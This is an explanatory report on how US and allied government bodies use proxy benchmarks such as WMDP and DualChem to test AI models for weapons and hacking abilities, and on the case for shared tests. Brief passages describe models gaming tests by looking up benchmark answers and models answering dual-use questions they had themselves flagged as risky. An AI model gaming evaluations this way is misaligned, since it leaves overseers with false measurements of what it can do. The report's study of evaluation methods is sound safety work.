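# Shared proxy benchmarks for AI safety testing in national laboratories and standards bodies

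## What proxy benchmarks are and which public bodies use them

Governments test advanced AI models to find out whether they could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into computer systems. In the United States, the main testers are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy (DOE) national laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA). Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other countries have their own testing institutes. Few of their tests measure these dangerous abilities directly. A laboratory cannot responsibly have a model coach a volunteer through making a dangerous pathogen, and it cannot publish an exam on warhead design. Testers instead rely on proxy benchmarks, which substitute for direct tests that would be too hazardous, secret or costly. When two institutions use different proxies, their results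 are hard to compare, and officials and researchers disagree about how to address this.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare several AI models. The construct is the ability or property they want to measure, such as skill in laboratory troubleshooting. The test protocol is everything about how they run the benchmark: prompts, tools, settings, number of attempts and scoring. In a school chemistry exam, the question paper is the benchmark, knowledge of chemistry is the construct, and the time limit, calculator rule and marking guide are part of the protocol. If the school changes the calculator rule, the marks may change even if the students' knowledge of chemistry stays the same.

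Proxy benchmarks make one or both of two substitutions. The first replaces hazardous content with harmless content, such as a question about growing an innocuous bacterium instead of a lethal one. The second replaces a complex ability with an easily scored task, such as a multiple-choice question about an experiment instead of the weeks of work the experiment takes. Either substitution can give misleading results on its own. Harmless content does so when a model performs much better on the harmless subject than on the hazardous one, perhaps because its developer removed the hazardous texts from its training data. An easily scored task does so when a model can answer questions about a procedure but cannot help anyone carry it out. Secrecy helps only with the first problem, because it allows a benchmark to use hazardous content. A classified multiple-choice exam on weapon design still tests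 only whether a model can answer questions.

### How one proxy was made

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) makes both substitutions, and the method used to build it is public. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It is still a good example of a proxy benchmark, although it is old and recent models answer most of its biology questions correctly.

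Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, the attacker comes up with an idea for an attack, then repeatedly designs, builds and tests an agent. In cybersecurity, the attacker gathers information on a target, finds a weakness, writes and delivers code to exploit it, and then keeps control of the machine undetected. In chemistry, the steps are buying materials, synthesis, purification, transport and use. The writers then wrote questions that an attacker might encounter along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

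Questions about the most dangerous steps would have turned the benchmark into a manual. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. General textbook biology or computing sits at the bottom, and the hazard itself, such as a recipe for smallpox, sits at the top. WMDP draws on the band between them, which includes expert-level virology and the reverse engineering of software. Inside that band the writers looked for knowledge with one of three relations to the hazard:

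- A precursor is something that people work on first. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible comes before the development of new viruses.
- A neighbour lies close by in the same subject. Questions on chemical synthesis range from innocent to grave, so the writers asked about matters near the boundary.
- A component is one part of the whole. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can deal with one of them without describing the weapon.

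Domain experts flagged the questions they still considered sensitive, and the team dropped them at once. Two additional experts judged every question in biology and chemistry, the subjects that had caused most of the concern. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess the whole set against US export-control rules.

The team withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from the public set and used them to check the public ones. It tested two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both sets before and after "unlearning", a procedure that strips selected knowledge out of a trained model. Each model's accuracy on the two sets was close, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the milder public questions can stand in for the more sensitive private ones, although it comes from two small models and one field. The check did not cover the other substitution, because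 both sets used the same question-and-answer format.

Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. In their view, a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the pieces of that knowledge in the right order.

An invented question about bread has the same form as a WMDP item:

> A loaf rises quickly and then collapses before it goes into the oven. Which change is most likely to help next time?
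>
> A. Add more yeast
> B. Leave the dough in a warmer place
> C. Shorten the final rise
> D. Use warmer water

The answer is C because the other three changes would all make the dough rise faster. Suppose the recipe for this loaf were a state secret. Anyone who could bake it would probably get the question right, and the question reveals nothing about the recipe. But many people who have never baked a decent loaf would also pick C.

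Sources give different question counts for WMDP, depending on the version. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* announced the first release, which had 4,157 questions. The version that Li and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in July 2024 has 3,668. Of these, 1,273 are on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity.

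The mix of topics within a field also affects the score. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions in the first release, 1,455 covered finding weaknesses and building the means to exploit them, and 21 covered gathering information on a target. Li and colleagues deliberately favoured the first topic because that stage is often the hardest part of an attack. The overall cybersecurity score therefore mostly reflects that stage. A model that went from getting all 21 information-gathering questions wrong to getting them all right would raise its overall score by less than one percentage point.

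The number of questions also limits how small a difference between two models a benchmark can detect. With accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% in biology and 76.5% in chemistry. The formula gives margins of 1.9 and 4.1 points, close to the reported 1.8 and 4.2. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 73.3% in chemistry, 3.2 points below Maverick, but with about 400 questions that gap is too small to show which model knows more.

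Protocols for WMDP differ even when the questions are identical. Li and colleagues took a model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest numerical weight as its next output, so every model always answers. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the version in the British government's open library of tests, prompts the model to write its answer in a fixed form and calculates simple accuracy, so a model can lose a point by refusing to answer. In the 2026 assessment, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, too few to matter much. A model with heavier safety training might refuse far more, and its score would then partly reflect its tendency to refuse.

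### The American testing bodies

NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce and is the federal government's leading institution for scientific measurement. It writes guidelines, supports voluntary standards, and tests companies' models by agreement with them.

NIST's AI testing centre has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). By autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change is consistent with an executive order that the trade news site ExecutiveGov described in October 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead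 of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates back to 2017, had the new wording by 30 September.

The NSA's AI Security Center is also now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The consortium of companies and universities that advises NIST began in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium and dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the reorganised consortium's six task groups deals with chemical and biological security. Readers tracing a test result through the records can treat AISI, CAISI and CAISSI as one body with a changing brief.

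NIST's current description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its tasks also include assessing foreign models and working with DOE and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods.

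DOE has seventeen national laboratories, some of which, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, work on nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the American stockpile. The laboratories have weapons scientists who may see classified nuclear data and secure computing facilities for running a model against that data, both of which NIST largely lacks. The NSA, part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. Its interest in AI testing is offensive hacking.

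In November 2024 the government brought these bodies together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by NIST's centre. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other first members: the Department of Defense (its digital and AI office and the NSA), the Department of Homeland Security (its cybersecurity agency), the Department of Health and Human Services (the National Institutes of Health) and the Department of Energy (DOE). The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names the ten DOE laboratories that joined: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.

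The members agreed to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model behave dangerously. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. That month, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations to date, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals would not hide what a model could do. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings.

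### Who tests for which hazard

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Department of Commerce divides the tests between them by hazard and level of secrecy. It dates from the summer of 2024, a few months before the taskforce existed.

| Hazard | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce (NIST) leads; DOE also performs them | DOE performs them |
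| Cyber | Commerce (NIST) leads | No body named |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Commerce (NIST) leads | No body named |

The last row concerns models that act on their own in harmful ways or escape human control.

One department is in charge of all testing for nuclear and radiological threats. Tests for chemical and biological threats can be duplicated, because Commerce leads the unclassified tests while DOE runs both unclassified and classified ones. Commerce also negotiates with companies for access for both departments, so both can easily receive the same model. The departments agreed to share information on techniques and outcomes "as appropriate", but did not agree on a common benchmark, a common protocol or a way to resolve conflicting results. NIST staff with a security clearance and a need to know may learn the outcomes and conclusions of DOE's classified tests, but the memorandum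 does not guarantee them access to the test items.

Suppose both departments test the same new model for how much it could help someone working with pathogens. NIST's centre might use several hundred questions with harmless content and score them automatically. A DOE laboratory might work from classified threat information, have virologists question the model for a week, and grade its answers. If the centre found little to worry about and the laboratory found a good deal, nobody could tell from the results alone whether the difference came from the content of the questions, their format, or elicitation, which is the effort each team put into adjusting prompts and tools until the model showed what it can do.

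The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and transfers no money. It runs for five years, until summer 2029, but the departments can agree to end it at any time, and either can withdraw on 30 days' notice.

### The orders of 2024 and what remains of them

The agencies had firmer instructions for a time under NSM-25, a national security memorandum of October 2024 that gave each of them testing duties with deadlines (White House, 2024).

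The Commerce Department, through AISI, was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release for every major hazard except nuclear. Within 180 days, it had to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable of their time), publish guidance on how developers should measure and manage risks, and develop or recommend benchmarks or other methods for measuring abilities in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The NSA had 120 days to become able to run rapid classified tests of offensive cyber skills, which filled the gap in the cyber row of the earlier agreement.

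DOE, mainly through the NNSA, had the same 120 days to seek a comparable capability for nuclear and radiological risks. The White House wanted both automated tests and human red-teaming. It asked for a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at a suitable level of classification, covering the model as delivered and, where appropriate, a version that testers had modified to improve its performance. The instructions for chemical and biological threats were more tentative. DOE, Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified tests, and DOE had 270 days to set up a pilot project. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake a test for the development of a weapon.

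Every agency that ran or funded safety tests of AI systems also had to send its results to AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. AISI would then have held results from different instruments in one place, making them easier to compare. Its annual report to the president had to cover whether the methods behind those results were adequate.

NSM-25 no longer authorises any of these duties. The earliest deadline for the new testing work was 120 days after the memorandum's date, so all the deadlines fell after President Biden left office in January 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" the old one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the new memorandum as an instruction to the military and the intelligence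 community to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the secretaries of energy and war and the director of national intelligence, among others, but not to the secretary of commerce, whose department houses NIST. Three days before signing it, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary assessment of frontier models' cyber capabilities. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two directives together as a turn towards caution after a year and a half of leaving companies mostly alone.

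Much of the testing did not depend on NSM-25. DOE and Commerce based their own memorandum on their general statutes. CAISI tests models under its agreements with developers and its current brief, which still includes work with DOE and the intelligence agencies. The status of TRAINS is less clear, because NIST presented the taskforce in 2024 as a way of carrying out NSM-25, and its count of more than ten participating agencies dates from the month before the rescission. The exchange of results has the weakest basis, since the 30-day rule is gone and the agreement between DOE and Commerce provides only for sharing what seems appropriate.

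A second memorandum between NIST and DOE, which NIST announced on 4 August 2026, does not appear to fill the gap. It is with DOE's Office of Science rather than the NNSA, and is part of the Genesis Mission, a government programme that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. NIST lists biotechnology, quantum science and materials as fields of cooperation. It also describes two projects of its own, one on AI agents for manufacturing, beginning with drones, and one on AI agents that detect and repair cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids. Neither project involves testing models for dangerous abilities. The two agencies are discussing further areas of cooperation, which could include safety testing, but for now the 2024 memorandum is the one that covers it.

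### Counterparts abroad

Other governments have built similar bodies. The best known is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, whose staff maintain Inspect, the open-source software behind the British version of WMDP described above. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada also have institutes. The Canadian institute's initials, CAISI, are the same as those of NIST's centre under its former name. The European Commission's AI Office has a comparable role in the European Union, with legal powers over developers that NIST does not have.

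These bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run several joint tests, and NIST reported that the American and British institutes examined a model together before its release. The DOE laboratories can reach these foreign partners through NIST under the 2024 memorandum, in which Commerce agreed to put DOE in touch with foreign governments and outside evaluators.

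## The case for one shared set of tests

If NIST, the DOE laboratories and the institutes abroad all ran the same benchmarks, officials could compare their results directly. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and AI developers, has promoted this idea. In February 2025 NIST's centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. Scale said that developers of any size would be able to test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with institutes around the world. That October the company announced a partnership with South Korea's institute and again called for a coordinated global effort based on shared standards (Scale AI, 2025).

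### What a common test makes possible

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in comments to NIST that benchmarking is a common way to compare models with one another and over time.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* makes such a comparison between its developer's coding model and three similarly capable open models, using the same WMDP questions for all four. The developer's model scored lowest in both subjects, with 78.1% in biology and 64.6% in chemistry. The next lowest, Qwen3-Coder, scored 83.2% and 65.9%. The biology gap is larger than chance would explain, but the chemistry gap could be due to chance. These results support the claim that the model is on par with or below its open rivals. Someone deciding whether to release a model can use that claim without knowing what score would be dangerous, because if attackers can already download a model that knows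 more, another one adds little. This argument would not have been possible if each developer had used its own questions.

Shared tests would also save money and expert time. If NIST, a DOE laboratory and the British institute each commissioned a set as large as WMDP, they would pay its $200,000 cost three times and probably approach many of the same experts. Each set would also need its own human volunteers, because a model's score is hard to interpret without human scores on the same questions.

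If agencies shared a set of tests, one could use another's findings. The American and British institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share findings, access to models and staff, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Microsoft describes its testing agreements with both institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. If both ran the same benchmark, American officials could use a British score for a new Microsoft model to see where it stood among the models they had already tested. Within the American government, NIST staff could interpret the outcome of a classified DOE test much more easily if it came with a score on a test that NIST also runs.

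Finally, developers could no longer pick the test that makes their model look safest. Suppose a company has five equally hard tests of the same ability, each with 600 questions, and its model would answer half of all such questions correctly. Chance moves the score on any one test by about two points either way. If the company runs all five and publishes only the lowest score, it will report about 47.6% on average. That distortion is small, but real tests also differ in difficulty and topic, so a company could lower its reported score much further by choosing among them.

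### What developers' reports leave out

Much of the evidence for a shared set of tests concerns the reports that companies and government institutes publish on the models they test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) drew on earlier reviews and its lead authors' reading of recent model reports, and found no widely used standard for documenting tests of dangerous abilities. Many reports did not properly explain how the testers ran an evaluation, what the results were, or how they affected the company's judgement of the danger.

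Some of the gaps make a score almost impossible to interpret. A company may claim that its model beats the human average without saying how expert the humans were, or may offer no human comparison at all. When a model scores badly, readers often cannot tell whether it lacks the ability, the testers did too little to draw it out, or safeguards interfered.

Companies also alter public tests. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, but made the questions open-ended. OpenAI reasonably wanted a harder and more realistic test. But outsiders can follow such a change only if the company documents it well, and they can no longer compare the score with results on the published version.

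McCaslin and colleagues also describe selective testing. Some companies publish results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if users got around the safeguards. In tests of general ability, companies have tried several variants of a model to get a good score on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. The researchers warn that the same could happen in safety testing, but do not claim it already has.

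STREAM is a proposed reporting standard with 28 criteria in six groups. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological hazards, though its developers expect it could easily extend to others.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were and how the testers marked them |
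| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the testers used and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | How many times they ran the test and how uncertain the score is |
| Baseline | 5 | Which people took the same test and how well they did |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would prove the conclusion wrong |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. All the information has to be in the report itself, so a company cannot refer readers to the paper that introduced the benchmark instead. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the company can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Twenty-three experts from government, companies, universities and civil society commented on drafts of the criteria. Five people then used a near-final version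 to score two real reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the first group with an invented case. The testers register in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. They chose 60% because science undergraduates score that high. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger, and the model would need more testing.

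STREAM would also work with separate tests, so the study supports the advocates' account of the problem better than it supports their solution. But a shared test would make the standard easier to meet. Seventeen of the 28 criteria, those on threat relevance, construction and baselines, mostly concern the test rather than the model. The body in charge of a shared test could write those answers once for everyone to reuse, and could set the 60% line before any developer knew its own score. Testers would still have to report elicitation, performance and interpretation for each model. Full marks would not mean that the test was good, because McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting.

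### Standard tests for the Department of Defense

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* applies the idea of standard tests to one very large buyer, the Department of Defense. It argues that the department has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and relies too heavily on vendor-led pilot projects. Scale began one of these pilots in February 2024. In its announcement (Business Wire, 2024), the company promised test sets for military support work, such as organising the findings of after-action reports, which units write after an operation.

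Under the proposal, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would keep a central repository of benchmarks and results. Staff could track a model's performance across versions and reuse tests wherever conditions were similar. Vendors would have to take part in benchmarking before the department awarded a contract, and procurement officers would attend workshops on how to use the scores. An internal team would try to break the models using classified threat information that vendors do not have. Testing would continue after deployment because performance can get worse over time.

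The Federation also wants tests of people and AI systems working together. It cites a military research programme on AI-controlled air combat, in which test pilots often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Benchmarking the software alone would not have revealed this problem.

The Federation asks for $10 million on top of an existing testing and research budget of $10 million. Some of it could come from the $500 million set aside for AI in the combatant commands, which direct American forces in particular regions or roles. The Federation also says that benchmarking advanced models can cost millions, so the increase would not cover many benchmarks.

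Most of these tests would show whether a system does its military job, such as identifying the right object in a satellite image, not whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The proposal is therefore more useful as a plan for organising shared tests than as evidence about proxies for dangerous abilities. The plan also depends on the department's power to refuse to buy from a company that will not take the test. NIST has no such power and tests models by voluntary agreement.

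The Federation would also involve civilian agencies. The White House budget office would convene the military offices and the council of federal chief AI officers, whose members could contribute the experience of DOE, Homeland Security and NIST. Those agencies would help maintain the repository, but the memo does not require them to use the repository's tests on their own models.

### DualChem

Scale and NIST's centre now have a test of a dangerous ability, and other institutions could share the test. On 28 October 2026 Scale announced DualChem, the first benchmark from their partnership. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on dual-use chemistry, which could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose. They cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI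 partnership* reports that Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

The government chose chemistry as the subject. Specialists from CAISSI and elsewhere in government advised on the test's scope and question categories. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The writers tried to ask what a working chemist might ask, and avoided the openly malicious requests that many earlier safety tests use.

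Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the margin of error on 600 questions is about four points, so the best models are clearly ahead of the average.

The researchers also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. Much of this large gain may have come from people passing on the model's answers, since the assisted group did no better than the average model on its own. The scores also don't measure whether participants could have carried out the work in a laboratory. Sehwag's announcement gives neither the number of participants nor the model they used.

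Sehwag was most surprised that models often gave substantive answers to questions they had marked as potentially dual-use. She had expected them to refuse when they rated the risk high and the benefit low, and to answer when they rated the reverse, but there was no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

Answering a dual-use question can be the right choice. Most people who ask how to purify a compound have an ordinary reason, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. The weak link between warnings and refusals is more worrying, because it suggests that recognizing a risk has little influence on what the models do next. Training a model to spot more risks would not be enough to fix this.

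*CyberDualEval* (2026) similarly found that current models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests about hacking. It sets three tasks for each of 430 cases based on software vulnerabilities, or 1,290 tasks in all. The model must analyse the weakness, write code to demonstrate it, and then write code to exploit it. The researchers score each response by how much it reduces the effort still needed for an attack. Two teams working on different hazards found much the same fault, which makes it less likely that either result comes from a quirk of one test. But the teams scored their models differently, so nobody can use the two results to tell whether a given model is worse at handling chemistry or hacking.

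DualChem has some of what a shared test needs, including government advice on its content and a large group of models for comparison. Scale also keeps the data private so that developers cannot train on it. NIST does the same in a separate testing programme, its AI Technology Evaluation (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026). But no other agency or laboratory appears to have adopted DualChem yet, and NIST does not seem to have published its own account of the test.

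Scale AI sells evaluations, so it would gain if governments settled on shared tests that it built. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the work "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Scale says it builds the benchmarks and does the technical testing, while the government supplies expertise and interprets the results for policy. Scale also works for leading AI developers, whose models may have to be graded with its tests. The DualChem results come from the company that built the test, so other agencies would have good reason to repeat them before relying on them, although none of this shows that the results are wrong.

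### One test for different missions

Agencies have different missions, and a single set of tests might suit none of them. The NSA cares about offensive hacking and the NNSA about nuclear weapons. A military command may want to know whether a model still works when an enemy is jamming its communications.

Agencies can disagree even about a single hazard. One agency might worry about a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, which is one of the examples in STREAM, while another might worry about a foreign state with its own weapons scientists. The first case calls for fairly basic questions, because basic help could make a difference to beginners, while the second calls for questions that trained specialists find hard. If a benchmark averaged both kinds of questions into one score, a model could improve a great deal on the hard ones without changing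 the score very much.

The Federation of American Scientists accepts much of this. It wants tests designed for particular regional commands and would prioritize them over broad commercial benchmarks.

Institutions can share a core set of tests and still add their own. Suppose NIST's centre and a DOE laboratory give a new model the same 300 chemistry questions in the same way. The laboratory then adds questions based on classified threat information, the centre adds a test of the model's safeguards, and each publishes its core score separately from its other results. If their core scores match but their conclusions differ, they should look for the cause in the additions. If the core scores differ, something went wrong in how they ran the test. With two separate tests, they could not tell these cases apart.

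A core does leave fewer questions for everything else. An agency that can run 600 questions and puts 300 of them in the core will have a margin of error of almost six points on the core score, compared with four for the full set. The agencies would therefore do best to build a core only where several of them test for the same thing. Chemical and biological hazards are the obvious place to start, since Commerce and DOE both test for them. A nuclear core would achieve little inside the American government, because DOE leads all the testing in that area.

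To agree on a core set of tests, the agencies would have to decide which attacker they are worried about and which abilities that attacker lacks. They would also have to decide how many questions each topic gets. Separate scores for each topic would make this easier, because an agency that cared mainly about synthesis could look at the synthesis score and ignore the average.

They would then need a common protocol. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores between 58.6% and 78.2% on the 408 WMDP chemistry questions, which the Code World Model team also used. The Beam team, like WMDP's creators, took the answer letter to which a model gave the highest probability, whereas the Code World Model team recorded refusals. The Code World Model team's top model in chemistry scored 76.5%, but the difference in method makes it unsafe to rank that model below the top one in the Beam report.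 As a useful precaution, the Beam team fixed the exact version of the questions so that every model in its comparison faced the same set.

The agencies would also have to specify which version of a model to test. Testers want a version with its safeguards removed to measure a model's chemistry knowledge, but they need the version the public will use to check whether it refuses dangerous requests. DualChem covers both knowledge and refusals, so an agency that adopted it might have to run it twice, once on each version.

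Agencies that share tests would not have to agree on what score is too high. NIST could treat a score of 60% as a reason for more tests while a military agency waited for 75%, and they could still compare their measurements. Each should set its threshold before seeing the results, as STREAM recommends.

The core questions have to be unclassified if foreign institutes and NIST staff without clearances are to run the test, so the most sensitive material must go into the additions. Somebody also has to store the questions, pay for new ones and retire the test when most models pass it. The 2024 memorandum between DOE and Commerce does not cover any of this, so the departments would need a new agreement. If they chose DualChem as the core, they would also have to agree on whether the government or Scale controls the questions.

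## The case for shared methods and separate tests

Institutions could instead agree on how to test and report, while each chooses its own tests. NIST and the International Network both published guidance of this kind in 2026. Neither document rules out a shared test, and the Network's directs evaluators to existing public benchmarks first. But a government laboratory could follow nearly all of the guidance while using test questions that no other institution sees.

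### Reasons for leaving the choice open

Tests become less useful as models improve. WMDP dates from 2024, and recent models already answer most of its biology questions correctly. As scores near the top, a test stops distinguishing strong models from one another, which evaluators call saturation. Standards take a long time to write, so if NIST's January draft had named particular tests, some might have been out of date before a final version appeared. Advice such as "report the margin of error" goes out of date more slowly.

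Sharing a test can make it less useful sooner. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, learning the test instead of the subject. His argument fits poorly with Scale's calls for a coordinated global effort, unless every institute that shares a test can keep it private.

Different missions are another reason for separate tests. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a platform where federal agencies try out AI models, and NIST's centre agreed to help it select and interpret benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. An agency using the platform may want to know whether a model summarises case files accurately, but a test of that is of no use to a DOE laboratory worried about nerve agents. Both the agency and the laboratory still have to decide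 how many questions to ask, write down their settings and check whether the model cheated. NIST's centre and the GSA also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies to adopt.

Finally, a reader who knows how an institution got a score can judge it without running the same test. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model scored 40% on 50 secret questions, with its safeguards on and one attempt per question. The margin of error is almost 14 points, and some of the wrong answers may have been refusals, so the reader can give the score less weight without seeing the questions. This makes shared methods attractive to agencies that keep their questions secret.

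### NIST AI 800-2

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The draft covers tests that software marks without a person judging each answer. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. It draws on the centre's work with leading American developers and on NIST's research into measurement.

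Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help a beginner with dangerous laboratory work. It would first write down the purpose of the test, because the purpose affects every later step. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft notes that high-stakes risk assessments may look at a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average. An institute worried about weapons would want to know the most that the model can do.

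Next, the institute names the construct, meaning the ability it wants to measure. "Finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure" is narrow enough to test, unlike "biology", which is too vague. Readers can also see from it that the result won't cover other abilities, such as obtaining materials.

The institute then picks a benchmark and records how it relates to the construct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which builds on the NIST draft, describes three possibilities: the benchmark measures the construct directly, it is conceptually related to what the evaluator wants to know, or it predicts a later outcome. Written questions about failed procedures directly measure skill at answering such questions, but they are only conceptually related to helping a beginner in the lab. For a proxy like this, the Network wants evaluators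 to build evidence of the relationship from threat models, use cases and expert knowledge, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

Choosing a benchmark also includes checking for contamination, which is a model's exposure to test items or answers during training. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language technology blog, reports that the draft recommends "canary strings", unique sequences placed in test files. If a model can reproduce a file's string, it was probably trained on that file.

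Four principles guide the test protocol: comparability, cost control, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and performance optimisation, NIST's term for elicitation. These principles can conflict. A model that gets more attempts and more computing time may show more of what it can do, but the test costs more and is harder to compare with a cheaper one. Evaluators can set and publish a limit, and DCOD gives the example of a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The draft also covers sensitivity analyses, in which testers change a setting, such as the wording of a prompt, to see how much the score changes.

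While running the test, the institute tracks the results and looks for bugs. Some are ordinary software faults. In others, the model scores well without doing the task, for example by looking up the benchmark's answers online. Neither problem shows up in an average score, so someone has to read the transcripts.

The analysis has to account for two sources of variation. A model may answer the same question differently between runs, and a different sample of questions would produce a different score. Running each question ten times reduces the first kind of uncertainty, but only adding more questions reduces the second. According to the draft, the statistics may still miss the effects of prompt format or the model's software environment.

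In its report, the institute should describe its methods, consider giving results for individual questions as well as the overall score, and limit its claims to what it tested. For example, it could say that the model answered 62% of written troubleshooting questions correctly under the stated settings, but not that the model can rescue a beginner's failed experiment. The draft treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice that the field has not yet settled on.

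No final version of AI 800-2 appears to have been published by late November 2026, and the Network's July document still cited the initial draft. NIST has since moved on to another type of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February. "SI" means super intelligence, and uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with their other resources alone. Uplift is much closer to what security officials want to know than a model's score on written questions, so this draft could matter more to them than AI 800-2.

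### The International Network's guidance

NIST's centre hosted the other Network members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026) said the resulting consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including its draft. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of agreement. Like the NIST draft, it says evaluators should have a clear objective, report enough for others to repeat the work, check its quality and estimate its uncertainty. It also says they should fit the test to its purpose, describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

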